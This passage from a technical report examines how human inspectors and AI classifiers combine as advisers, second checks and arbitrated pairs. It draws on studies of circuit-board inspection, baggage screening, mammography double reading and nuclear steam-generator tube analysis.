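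Marks do not always lead to a wider search. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast their result with a mammography study by Gommers and others, in which radiologists using AI looked at less of the breast, spent longer looking at the lesions, and were more accurate. A narrower search saves effort if the marks are right but leaves less chance of finding what the classifier missed. A message that the image contains no target might have a similar effect. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* uses a model of visual search to predict that people will stop looking sooner when an aid reports nothing.

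Inspectors could instead see the classifier's marks only when they ask for them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared marks that appeared automatically with marks that people could call up. People made fewer false alarms when the marks appeared only on request. Incorrect marks increased false alarms under both arrangements, so people were still misled by marks they had asked for.

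The timing of advice seems to affect how people search more than how they weigh a verdict. In the simulated baggage task with a 93%-accurate aid, performance was similarly poor whether the verdict came before or after the image. Bartlett and McCarley cite an earlier experiment that also found little difference. So delaying advice probably won't stop operators from underusing it. But if the software requires the operator's verdict before it shows any advice, the plant has a record of what the operator would have decided alone, and can count how often the advice corrected an error and how often it caused one.

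### Where advice has helped

People often do better with a classifier's advice than without it. Detection rose in all three of Bartlett and McCarley's experiments. In the electronics experiment, the detector's alarms helped screeners find more bombs in trays than colleagues without one, although the screeners' false alarms nearly doubled. The case against advisory use rests mainly on comparing people who receive advice with the classifier alone or with a statistical ideal.

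Inexperienced people gain the most from an aid. Chavaillaz and colleagues had 30 certified screeners and 30 students look for guns and knives, and gave half of each group an aid. The aid raised the students' d′ from 1.15 to 1.49 but left the screeners' almost unchanged (2.29 without it, 2.33 with it). This fits the experiment on explosives detectors in which screeners with less than a year in the job benefited more widely than experienced ones.

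The screeners were not simply ignoring the aid. Both groups rejected bags more readily when they had it, and the average d′ and criterion of each group imply roughly these rates:

| | Weapons found without aid | Weapons found with aid | False alarms without aid | False alarms with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 48% | 67% | 11% | 15% |
| Certified screeners | 76% | 84% | 6% | 9% |

The aid affected the screeners much like an instruction to reject bags more readily. This may be useful at a checkpoint where a missed gun is much worse than a needless search, but a manager could perhaps get the same effect for less money by giving screeners that instruction.

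The screeners also followed the aid more closely than the students did, with compliance of 76% against 58% and reliance of 96% against 88%. The aid always raised an alarm when a weapon was present, so high reliance could not do harm and the experiment could not reveal omission errors. Half of the images contained a weapon, so most alarms were correct and participants had little reason to disregard them. Neither condition holds at an airport, where real threats are extremely rare and detectors miss some of them.

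Difficulty alone does not make people reject advice. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants classifying shapes sought more help on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it. Correct cues made their decisions more efficient, especially in the difficult task, while unreliable aids could hinder them. The screeners who overruled more alarms on difficult images were using a detector whose alarms were mostly false.

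Advice thus tends to help most when the inspector is weak and the classifier's alarms are credible. But weak inspectors are also the most likely to make a good classifier's verdicts worse. In Zhou's experiment, the human contribution to the two-level alarm shrank from 70% to 11% as the software improved. In the dot-image task, where the aid's d′ was 3 and the volunteers' about 2, the volunteers made the aid's answers worse. So even if inspectors do better with a classifier than without it, that alone does not justify giving them the final word on its alarms.

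## The classifier as one of two checks

When the classifier serves as a second check, a fixed rule makes the final decision instead of the operator. On the example line, the either-rejects rule lets only 2 of the 100 defective boards escape if the operator still catches 8 of the 10 that the classifier missed. This may depend on what the operator knows about the classifier's check.

### Order, blinding and disclosure

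A plant that uses both a classifier and a human inspector has to decide which checks first, whether to show the first verdict to the second checker, and whether to tell the inspector when a verdict came from a machine.

A check is *blinded* if the checker cannot see the other checker's verdict. If both checks are blinded, their order should make little difference to the errors. A classifier that goes second is blinded unless an engineer feeds it the human's verdict, but a human who goes second needs software that hides the classifier's marks. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software in English breast screening, where both readers are human, can show the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. A determined reader could still look for that opinion in the paper notes.

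A second checker who sees the first verdict may agree too easily with a rejection or search less carefully after a pass. Which of these does harm depends on how the verdicts are combined. Under the either-rejects rule, agreeing with a rejection changes nothing because the board already fails, but a careless search after a pass lets defects escape. Under the both-must-reject rule, a board that the first checker passed will pass anyway, so the harm comes from agreeing with false rejects. Under arbitration, both can do harm, because the arbitrator sees a board only if the two checkers disagree.

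If the second checker can see the first verdict and has the final word, the first checker acts as an adviser, even if the organisation calls the arrangement double reading.

### Social loafing

In psychology, *social loafing* is the tendency to put less effort into a task in a team than alone. As summarised in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), theory predicts that people loaf more when nobody is likely to evaluate their own contribution, the task seems unimportant, their partner performs well, or their work duplicates their partner's.

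Second checks meet several of these conditions almost by design. The two checks duplicate work, a good classifier is a partner that performs well, and missed defects are seldom found soon enough to trace to an inspector. In theory, people may also do the opposite and work harder to make up for a weak partner, which psychologists call social compensation. Cymek adds that people loaf less on difficult tasks because they feel the team needs their contribution.

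### Circuit boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested whether people also loaf when their partner is a machine. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small window that followed the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board a student searched and for how long.

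Of the 42 students, 22 worked alone. The other 20 inspected boards after an industrial robot arm, which they had watched appear to photograph some of the boards. They saw red marks around the defects the robot had supposedly found, and could add or remove marks. The robot analysed nothing, and the experimenters had supplied the marks.

The marks covered 91 of the 96 defects. The five unmarked defects were all in the last quarter of the images, after the robot had apparently found all 72 earlier defects. Students who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone. Yet both groups spent about the same time searching each image (19 seconds at first and 11 by the end) and uncovered about the same share of each board (88% to 92%). Both also said they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with the robot kept moving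 the window over the boards but paid less attention to what it showed.

If the students kept all the correct marks, the arrangements would compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Escapes (of 96 defects) |
|---|---|
| Student alone | about 19 |
| Robot alone | 5 |
| Robot, then student, as observed | 1.7 |
| Robot, then student who does as well as the solo students | 0.8 |

Working with the robot thus led to twice as many escapes as expected from solo performance, but the second check still caught about two-thirds of the defects the robot missed. On the example line, a similar rise in the operator's miss rate would increase escapes under the either-rejects rule from 2 to about 4.

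The size of the loss is uncertain because the estimate comes from five defects and 42 students. The published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.8 defects.

Loafing may not be the only cause. Students working alone found defects throughout the session, on about one image in four, but students with the robot saw 240 images in a row without an unmarked defect. The low-prevalence effect could therefore have made them miss more of the five unmarked defects that followed. Making inspectors individually accountable might reduce loafing, whereas planting unmarked defects would address low prevalence and also show inspectors that the machine makes mistakes.

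### Blinded and unblinded pairs

Cymek ran two further experiments with human partners, one blinded and one unblinded. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among similar-looking Fs. Only a tenth of the images contained a target, and a coloured frame warned participants who took too long. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone, about 20 believed they were the first of two inspectors, and about 20 believed they were the second. Cymek then paired the results of first and second inspectors and applied the either-rejects rule, counting a target as found if either had marked it.

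In the blinded experiment, people showed no sign of loafing in either position. Pairs spent 15.3 seconds on each image and found 71% of the targets, while people working alone spent 8.0 seconds and found 40%. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 in 320 images compared with 1.6.

Two solo inspectors working independently would have found about 64% of the targets between them. The pairs did better because the first inspectors found 50% and the second inspectors 46%, both somewhat more than solo inspectors found, although these differences were not statistically significant. If their errors had been independent, pairs with those rates would have found about 73%, so their misses overlapped only a little.

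In the unblinded experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but were placed by a script. The script marked every target in the first three quarters of the images and none of the nine targets in the last quarter.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: share of image searched | 88.6% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Blinded: targets found (of 9 per quarter) | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
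| Unblinded: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Unblinded: share of image searched | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Unblinded: targets found in last quarter (of 9) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Unblinded: false alarms (in 320 images) | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Unblinded second inspectors searched for significantly less time than first inspectors. But loafing is defined by comparison with people working alone, and second inspectors searched for only slightly less time than solo inspectors, a difference that was not significant. About two-thirds of the gap between first and second inspectors came from first inspectors working longer than solo inspectors, perhaps because they knew a colleague would see their marks.

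The clearest change was that second inspectors raised significantly fewer false alarms than first inspectors or people working alone. For three quarters of the session, every real target already had a mark, so second inspectors had good reason to believe that anything unmarked was harmless. The contingent-criterion model predicts that they would set a higher criterion for unmarked areas.

Unblinded pairs still found far more targets than people working alone (67% against 36% in the last quarter), and nearly as many as blinded pairs. However, these pairs were formed only in the analysis, so the second inspectors never saw the real first inspectors' marks and could not remove any false alarms among them. A real unblinded pair might therefore raise fewer than 4.3 false alarms if its rule lets the second inspector remove marks.

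### Pairs of radiologists

Professional readers seem to be influenced mainly by a colleague's recalls. Cooper and colleagues analysed the screening records of 1.1 million women at 43 English centres. For about a third of the women, the second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader agreed in 69.8% of cases if blinded and 74.7% if not. When the first reader had passed her, the second reader recalled her in 2.3% of cases either way.

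English centres send disagreements to arbitration, so when a second reader goes along with a doubtful recall, no one gets the chance to reverse it. The final recall rate was 4.16% when second readers could see the first reader's decision and 3.96% when they could not, and cancer detection was similar. Part of the difference in recalls probably comes from differences between centres, because first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded.

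The equal 2.3% figures suggest that unblinded readers did not relax after a colleague's pass, but the overall recall rate might not show a fall in the number of cancers found, because nearly all of the women whom the first reader passed were healthy. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which blinded pairs found 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs found 76%. The programme recalled a woman if either reader wanted to, so a second reader could not affect detection by agreeing with a recall. The unblinded second readers had therefore probably found fewer of the cancers that their colleagues missed. The blinded pairs also sent more healthy women for biopsies.

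Even a blinded second reader finds fewer cancers per recall than the first reader. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 mammograms, first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 (21%) had cancer. Second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 (13%) had cancer. The second percentage was lower because the first readers had already found most of the cancers.

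### An AI system as first reader

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, compared AI and human first readers using mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system acted as first readers. Four other radiologists then each read every woman's mammograms, with marks from the AI system in about half of the cases and from a radiologist in the rest. A computer randomly chose the source of the marks and whether to tell the second reader what it was. With two breasts per woman and four second readers, this gave 1,760 double readings.

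The second reader's decision was final, so the AI system's role was close to an adviser's.

| | Cancers missed | Healthy breasts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 16.4% | 28.5% | 74.0% |
| AI system, then radiologist | 14.8% | 20.5% | 80.8% |
| First radiologist alone, on average | 15.7% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| Radiologist, then another radiologist | 9.3% | 16.4% | 85.0% |

(The study's abstract presents the second row as the AI system's own performance, but the detailed results show that it is the final outcome after the second reader.)

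AI-first reading was less accurate overall, mainly because the AI system flagged nearly twice as many healthy breasts as the radiologists did and second readers cleared only some of them. The researchers had set the AI system's threshold to match the radiologists' detection rate. They estimate that at a prevalence of 0.6%, AI-first reading would recall 208 women in 1,000 and human-first reading 168. Both rates are several times the recall rate in the English programme. The readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the many cancers in the set may have made them more suspicious.

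Second readers nevertheless corrected the AI system's errors more often than a colleague's. When Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI system had read first as when a radiologist had. Second readers also corrected errors more often when they knew which of the two had made the first reading, doing so in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. These percentages include readings with no error to correct, so the share of errors corrected was higher.

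The twofold difference in odds may overstate how differently readers treat a machine. The analysis adjusts for whether the first reader was wrong, but not for the kind of error. Most of the AI system's errors were false alarms, some of them easy to recognise. Second readers rejected 63% of its false marks on large benign calcifications but 21% of those on benign masses. Across all first readers, second readers reversed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and caught 20 of 52 misses (38%). A first reader whose errors are mostly false alarms will therefore seem easier to correct, even if second readers treat it like any other.

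The effect of disclosure is better evidence of scrutiny, because the choice was random and the marks looked the same whatever their source. Other research on labels is mixed. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. The paper also cites Madhavan and Wiegmann, who found that people penalised machine experts more heavily than human experts with the same error rate.

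Second readers dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI system. There were about 184 AI-first readings of breasts with cancer, so these dismissals account for about 7 percentage points of the 14.8% missed. If the readers had kept those marks, AI-first reading would have missed about 8% of cancers, slightly fewer than human-first reading. An either-rejects rule would have kept the marks, but it would also have kept all of the AI system's false alarms. Disclosure doesn't seem to have caused the dismissals, since seven occurred with it and six without.

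### Why students loafed and radiologists scrutinised

The students seem to have trusted the robot too much, and the radiologists sometimes trusted the AI system too little. These findings conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. The robot study compared students who had a partner with students who had none, while the mammography study compared two kinds of partner. The second readers in the mammography study always had a first reader's marks. They may have examined the AI system's marks closely and still searched the unmarked areas less carefully than they would have alone.

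The machines also differed in reliability. The robot had made no errors for 240 images, while the AI system flagged more than a quarter of healthy breasts. The radiologists had also received a summary of the AI system's performance and common failures. Earlier experiments that Cymek reviews suggest that knowing how reliable the first checker is affects the second check. In one, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when it was less reliable. In another, inspectors looked for flaws in images of a copper part. Those who believed that the first inspector was highly experienced found no fewer flaws than the others, apparently because they could see that the first inspector had found only 66% of the flaws.

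Inspectors notice a classifier's false alarms more easily than its misses, because a false alarm marks something harmless, while they learn of a miss only by finding the defect themselves. Raising the classifier's threshold could therefore make it seem more reliable, since inspectors would see fewer false alarms, even though it would miss more defects. If inspectors then searched less carefully, they would also find a smaller share of the defects it missed. No experiment described here tested this directly, but it is consistent with how both the students and the radiologists behaved.

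Expertise reduces the influence of another verdict but does not remove it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) covers 83,265 Scottish screens in which second readers could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. The records do not show who looked, and agreement was not significantly associated with cancer detection.

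Advice from AI has produced much larger effects in the laboratory. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI system's suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from about 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Hiring experienced inspectors therefore doesn't replace blinding them to the classifier's output if its errors are plausible.

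Competing work may also matter. In an earlier double-checking experiment by Cymek and Manzey, participants checked chemicals while doing two other tasks. Unblinded second inspectors cut their checking substantially, but blinded ones did not. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The experts relied more on the AI system under time pressure, and those with more professional experience relied on it less. In about 7% of cases, they abandoned a correct estimate for the AI system's wrong one.

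### Running the classifier after the human

A plant can also have the operator inspect every board without help, then run the classifier on the boards the operator passed. Any board it flags gets a second look. The operator's first verdict is independent of the classifier, and there are no marks to encourage a careless search. Operators might still relax if they know a classifier will follow, although Cymek's first inspectors, who knew a colleague would follow, did not.

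On the example line, the operator passes 20 defective boards and 9,702 good ones. The classifier flags 18 of the defective boards and about 485 of the good ones. If someone reviews these 503 boards with the operator's usual error rates, and all errors are independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Escapes | False rejects | Human inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 20 | 198 | 10,000 |
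| Classifier rejects boards that the operator passed | 2 | 683 | 10,000 |
| Classifier returns them for a second look | 6 | 208 | 10,503 |

A 5% increase in inspections prevents most of the escapes and adds only about 10 false rejects. But only 3.6% of the returned boards are defective, compared with 15% of all the boards the classifier would flag, because the operator has already rejected most of the defective ones. The reviewer therefore has to stay alert through many false alarms, and the cry-wolf effect is a greater danger here than with an adviser that flags boards from the start.

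Medical studies show how widely the yield of such a check can vary. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, an algorithm looked for blood clots in the lungs on 1,534 heart scans that radiologists had already reported. Reviewers examined the 17 cases where its results appeared to conflict with the report and found 10 missed clots. Of the other seven cases, two had clots that the reports did mention, and five had no confirmed clot. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* found that AI output and radiologists' reports differed on 546 of 650 chest scans, but the reviewing radiologist sided with the original report in all but two. That study counted any difference in the number, size or location of nodules as a discrepancy, so the rule for returning an item can matter as much as the classifier.

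A classifier may also flag things that are not worth finding. In *Worthwhile or Not?*, an AI system checked routine brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). It found 63 of 67 suspicious spots that the original reports had not mentioned. Expert readers rated 14 of the 63 as certain aneurysms, 15 as likely and 34 as unlikely.

Whether a classifier catches misses better than a second human depends on how much its errors differ from the first human's. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* examined 3,902 head scans for bleeding. The algorithms flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of them, so the other 8 would have passed a check by two humans. The comparison favours the algorithms because it counts a bleed if any of the three flagged it. Reviewers examined only scans that at least one radiologist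 or algorithm had called positive, so the results omit bleeds that everyone missed.

Software can limit the second look to places that the human did not mark. *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for chest X-rays. A detector draws boxes around suspected abnormalities, the software discards any box that overlaps one of the radiologist's marks, and the radiologist can accept or reject the rest. To simulate misses, the researchers deleted one mark from about 30% of the abnormal images. The system found 78% of the deleted abnormalities, and 44% of its suggestions were correct, so for every 100 misses it would make about 78 correct suggestions and 99 wrong ones.

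It would probably perform worse on real misses. The researchers deleted marks at random, whereas radiologists tend to miss abnormalities that are hard to see, which may be hard for the detector too. Half of the X-rays were abnormal, and if fewer had been, a larger share of the detector's suggestions would have been wrong.

The person who takes the second look also matters. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed human judgements from 10 datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. People adopted the AI system's answer in only 34% of cases where it correctly disagreed with them, but kept their own correct judgement in 80% of cases where its advice was wrong. An operator who reviews their own passed boards might be just as reluctant to change a verdict. If the operator on the example line accepted only 34% of the 18 correct alarms,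 about 14 defective boards would escape instead of 6.

Some services therefore have other people do the second review. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, an evaluation across NHS Wales, pathologists completed their reports before the AI system examined the slides. At least two expert pathologists then discussed any discrepancy and agreed on a final diagnosis.

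## Arbitration when the two checks disagree

An arbitrator sees only items that at least one of the two checkers has flagged, so cannot catch a defect that both passed. Compared with rejecting every flagged item, arbitration removes false rejects but cannot reduce escapes and may add to them, as it did on the example line. The NHS Breast Screening Programme in England tells its mammogram readers that arbitrators cannot increase the sensitivity of the reading but can reduce unnecessary recalls.

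### Disagreements only, or every flagged item

Each English screening service chooses which cases to arbitrate. Some arbitrate only disagreements and recall every woman whom both readers flagged. Others arbitrate every case that at least one reader flagged, which the programme advises for services that recall too many women. A third reader or a small panel makes the decision.

On the example line, the choice would have these effects:

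| Boards sent to arbitration | Arbitrations | Escapes | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (either-rejects rule) | 0 | 2 | 683 |
| Disagreements only | 699 | 7 | 23 |
| Every flagged board | 781 | 22 | 14 |

Arbitrating the 82 boards that both checkers rejected isn't worthwhile here, because it saves about 10 good boards but lets about 14 more defective ones escape. The loss would be smaller in practice, because 72 of the 82 boards are defective, and an arbitrator who knew that both checkers had rejected a board would need little further evidence to reject it.

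In breast screening, most women whom both readers recall are healthy, so reviewing agreed recalls as well as disagreements could spare more women an unnecessary clinic visit. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* gives figures for five British services. At one that arbitrated only disagreements, 3.2% of women went to a clinic without arbitration because both readers had recalled them, although screening found cancer in only 0.7% of all women screened. The three services that arbitrated only disagreements sent 2.7% to 3.9% of all women screened to arbitration, while the two that arbitrated every woman flagged by either reader sent 5.6% and 12.1%.

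The cancers that arbitrators dismiss are harder to count. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, followed 815 women about whom two human readers at one British unit had disagreed. Consensus meetings recalled 312 of the women, and 40 of those recalled had cancer. That total excludes any cancers among the 503 women whom the meetings returned to routine screening. A *review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* found only 26 relevant papers, few prospective studies, and too little follow-up or reporting of interval cancers.

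### An AI system as second reader at two London centres

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, published in March 2026, Warren, Venton and colleagues had real arbitrators settle disagreements between a person and an AI system. They used the records of 50,000 women from two London centres and followed the women for long enough to count cancers that had been dismissed. They excluded 4,398 women, nearly all because the AI system could not process their images, and analysed the remaining 45,602.

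One arm of the study used the verdicts of the two people who had originally read each mammogram. The other replaced the second reader's verdict with that of Google's AI system. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms under each centre's usual rule. They could see any earlier mammograms and, in the AI arm, boxes around suspicious areas but no scores. Because new panels arbitrated both arms, the comparison did not rely on arbitration decisions that doctors had made years earlier under different conditions.

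In the table, a woman counts as recalled before arbitration if either checker flagged her.

| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 723 cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| 352 cancers found at the original screen | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| 136 cancers diagnosed between screens | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
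| 235 cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Judging from the percentages, the human and the AI system together flagged 473 cancers, 70 more than the two humans. After arbitration, the difference was only 9 cancers (356 against 347), or 1.2 percentage points of sensitivity (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). The study showed that replacing the second reader with the AI system did not make detection appreciably worse, but it did not show an improvement.

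Arbitration still mainly prevented unnecessary recalls. In the AI arm, it spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall and dismissed 117 cancers, or about 33 women spared for each cancer dismissed. In the human arm, the ratio was about 42 to 1.

Sensitivity is near 50% because Warren and colleagues counted as a case every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, including those found at the next three-yearly screen. The original screen found only 352 of the 723 cancers, so a service that repeated all its original decisions would score 48.7%. This definition also favours the human arm on the 352, because a cancer could enter that group only if the original human readers had led to its discovery.

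### More arbitration, less reading

Replacing the second reader halved the number of ordinary readings but raised arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations rose 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, from 891 to 2,158, and 22% at the centre that arbitrated every flagged woman, from 2,558 to 3,125.

Differences in how often the two checks agreed explain much of the gap. At the disagreements-only centre, the published rates imply that two human readers agreed to recall about 750 women, but the first reader and the AI system agreed on only about 360. Second readers there could see the first reader's decision, which may have encouraged them to agree, but the AI system did not have that information. With the AI system, a panel reviewed many false alarms that would otherwise have sent a woman straight to a clinic. This is probably why the centre's final recall rate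 fell from 4.3% to 3.7%, while the other centre's hardly changed.

The human readers had also adapted to their centre's rule. At the centre where a panel reviewed every recall, one or both readers flagged 11.2% of healthy women, compared with 6.4% at the other centre. After arbitration, the two centres' false-recall rates were almost the same. An AI system with the same threshold at both centres would therefore suit one workflow better than the other, and Warren and colleagues advise vendors to set the threshold for each workflow.

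Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40% (36% at one centre and 44% at the other), assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. This seems generous, because their published counts give a fall of about 34% on the same assumption, or 31% if two people also read the mammograms that the AI system could not process. The saving is large either way, but it may not free the people needed for arbitration, because some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate.

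### The 93 dismissed cancers

The AI system had flagged 93 of the 117 cancers that panels dismissed in the AI arm. The original screen had found 13 of those 93, another 28 appeared between screens, and 52 were found at the next round.

The AI system had flagged about 332 of the cancers found at the original screen, and the panels dismissed only 4% of those flags. It had also flagged about 105 of the later cancers, and the panels dismissed 80 of those flags (76%). They dismissed 74% of its false alarms (2,307 of 3,124), so for the later cancers they were about as likely to uphold a correct alarm as a false one.

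Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the work, write that panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI system in these 93 cases. The locations of the marks suggest a more complicated picture. Experts who took no part in the arbitration had recorded where the cancer was, or would later appear, for 84 of the 93 women:

| What the AI system had marked | Women |
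|---|---|
| The cancer, and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, and other areas | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong places | 36 |

In the 36 cases where the AI system marked only healthy tissue, it correctly flagged a woman with cancer but gave the panel no good reason to recall her. The panel was right to reject those marks, though further examination might still have found the cancer. There is a stronger case for calling the dismissals mistakes for the 24 women whose only mark was on the cancer.

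Earlier mammograms may have contributed to the dismissals. Three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all women arbitrated in the AI arm. If a panel saw no change since the last screen and knew that the AI system had not looked at the earlier images, it had reason to discount the system's alarm. False marks may also have distracted the panels. The 93 women averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer.

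Even a reasonable panel will dismiss some cancers when nearly everyone it reviews is healthy. Across both arms, 93% of arbitrations concerned women without cancer. Panels in the human arm dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the original readers and panels had found, slightly more than the 24 dismissed in the AI arm, so the problem does not depend on distrust of AI.

### Modelled arbitrators and real ones

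The companion study, which tested the same system on 115,973 mammograms at five services, used no new arbitrators. Working alone, the system was more sensitive than the first reader, but it recalled more women (6.5% against 5.5%) and had slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). It flagged about a quarter of the cancers that later appeared between screens and marked the exact location in 58% of those.

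The researchers calculated that replacing the second reader with the AI would reduce human readings before arbitration by 46%, from 249,916 to 133,943. The lower figure includes double readings of the images the AI could not process. Arbitrations would rise by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408, and total reading time would fall by 32%.

They also calculated that cancer detection would rise by about 18%, but that figure counts cancers that reach arbitration or go straight to a clinic. Arbitration panels can remove much of such a gain. Before arbitration, the AI arm in Warren and colleagues' study was ahead by 17%, with 10.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 8.8. Afterwards, the rates were 7.8 and 7.6.

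Other researchers have tried to simulate the arbitrator from old verdicts, but the AI system creates disagreements that nobody arbitrated at the time. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* used the original arbitration verdict if there was one and otherwise the original second reader's opinion. Where no arbitration had taken place, the two human readers had agreed, so this method always uses their opinion over the AI system's. The results therefore leave out any cancer that only the AI system flagged, however obvious the mark, and any false alarm from the system that a real panel might have upheld.

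*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, filled in missing arbitration decisions with a simulated arbitrator about as accurate as the original ones. This lets some of the extra cancers flagged by the AI system pass arbitration, but it assumes that people judge the system's alarms as well as they judge disputes between colleagues. The London panels upheld nearly all of the AI alarms on cancers that people had found but only a quarter of those on later cancers, so using arbitrators' average accuracy in ordinary disputes could be far too optimistic. Sossavi and colleagues, who compared AI and human first readers, add that retrospective simulations may underestimate the amount of arbitration.

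In a live study in Germany, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI system to the two human readers for 15,356 women. A consensus meeting reviewed the case of every woman flagged by either reader or given the system's highest score.

| | Two readers | Two readers and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women sent to the consensus meeting | 1,403 | 2,264 |
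| Women recalled | 689 | 838 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 |

The system alone sent 861 women to the meeting, which recalled 149 of them and found 10 cancers. Real panels can therefore uphold correct alarms for cancers that both readers missed, though this took 86 extra arbitrations per cancer found. Nine of the 10 cancers were invasive, all of a type with low growth markers. Lehnen and colleagues did not follow up the other 712 women for later cancers, so their study cannot show how many correct alarms the meeting dismissed.

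### Arbitration in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors use a similar procedure for steam generators, in which thin metal tubes separate a reactor's cooling water from the water it boils. During a shutdown, inspectors pass a probe through the tubes to induce electric currents in the metal, and analysts look for signal disturbances caused by cracks. A primary and a secondary analyst examine the recordings independently. If neither finds a flaw, the tube gets no further analysis. Two resolution analysts review everything else, including flaws that the first two agree on. If the resolution analysts cannot decide, an independent analyst does.

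The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had Argonne National Laboratory test this procedure on a mock-up with hundreds of artificial flaws. As NRC's *Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin* describes, 11 teams analysed the same recordings. For three cracks with signals that were hard to interpret, the 33 results were:

| Result | Number of team results |
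|---|---|
| All analysts called the crack | 13 |
| Resolution analysts dismissed a correct call | 13 |
| Resolution analysts called a crack that at least one earlier analyst had missed | 4 |
| No analyst called the crack | 3 |

One of the three cracks was very short but went 99% of the way through the tube wall, and the resolution analysts in six teams dismissed it. The Argonne researchers suggested limiting the resolution analysts' influence on such signals. They picked the three cracks as difficult examples, so the table does not give a general error rate. Their advice still makes sense at this stage of the inspection, because a call from the first probe usually leads only to a closer examination with another probe.

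These analysts were all human, but plants have long automated part of the work. Zetec (2016), a supplier of such software, cites a 2015 industry survey in which over 95% of plants used automated analysis for the secondary check. Framatome's *AIDA Integrated Data Analysis Platform* (2025) offers both fully automatic and manual analysis. According to the NRC's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data*, software can replace the primary analyst, the secondary analyst or both.

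If software does both checks, industry guidelines require two independent systems and recommend that at least one team of people review how the software has characterised the signals. Products from different vendors may not count as independent if they use similar detection algorithms. Independence matters because two programs that miss the same kind of crack would both pass the tube, leaving no disagreement to send to the resolution analysts. The software that Argonne tested relied on preset rules, and according to the NRC publication, such programs can miss new kinds of damage or signals that a person would notice.

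In the Argonne procedure, the independent analyst also reviewed a sample of 40 test sections to see whether the team was missing flaws. A plant that arbitrates only flagged boards could add a similar check on the boards that both checkers passed, since arbitration would not catch defects they both missed.

### Earlier images, better marks and stricter thresholds

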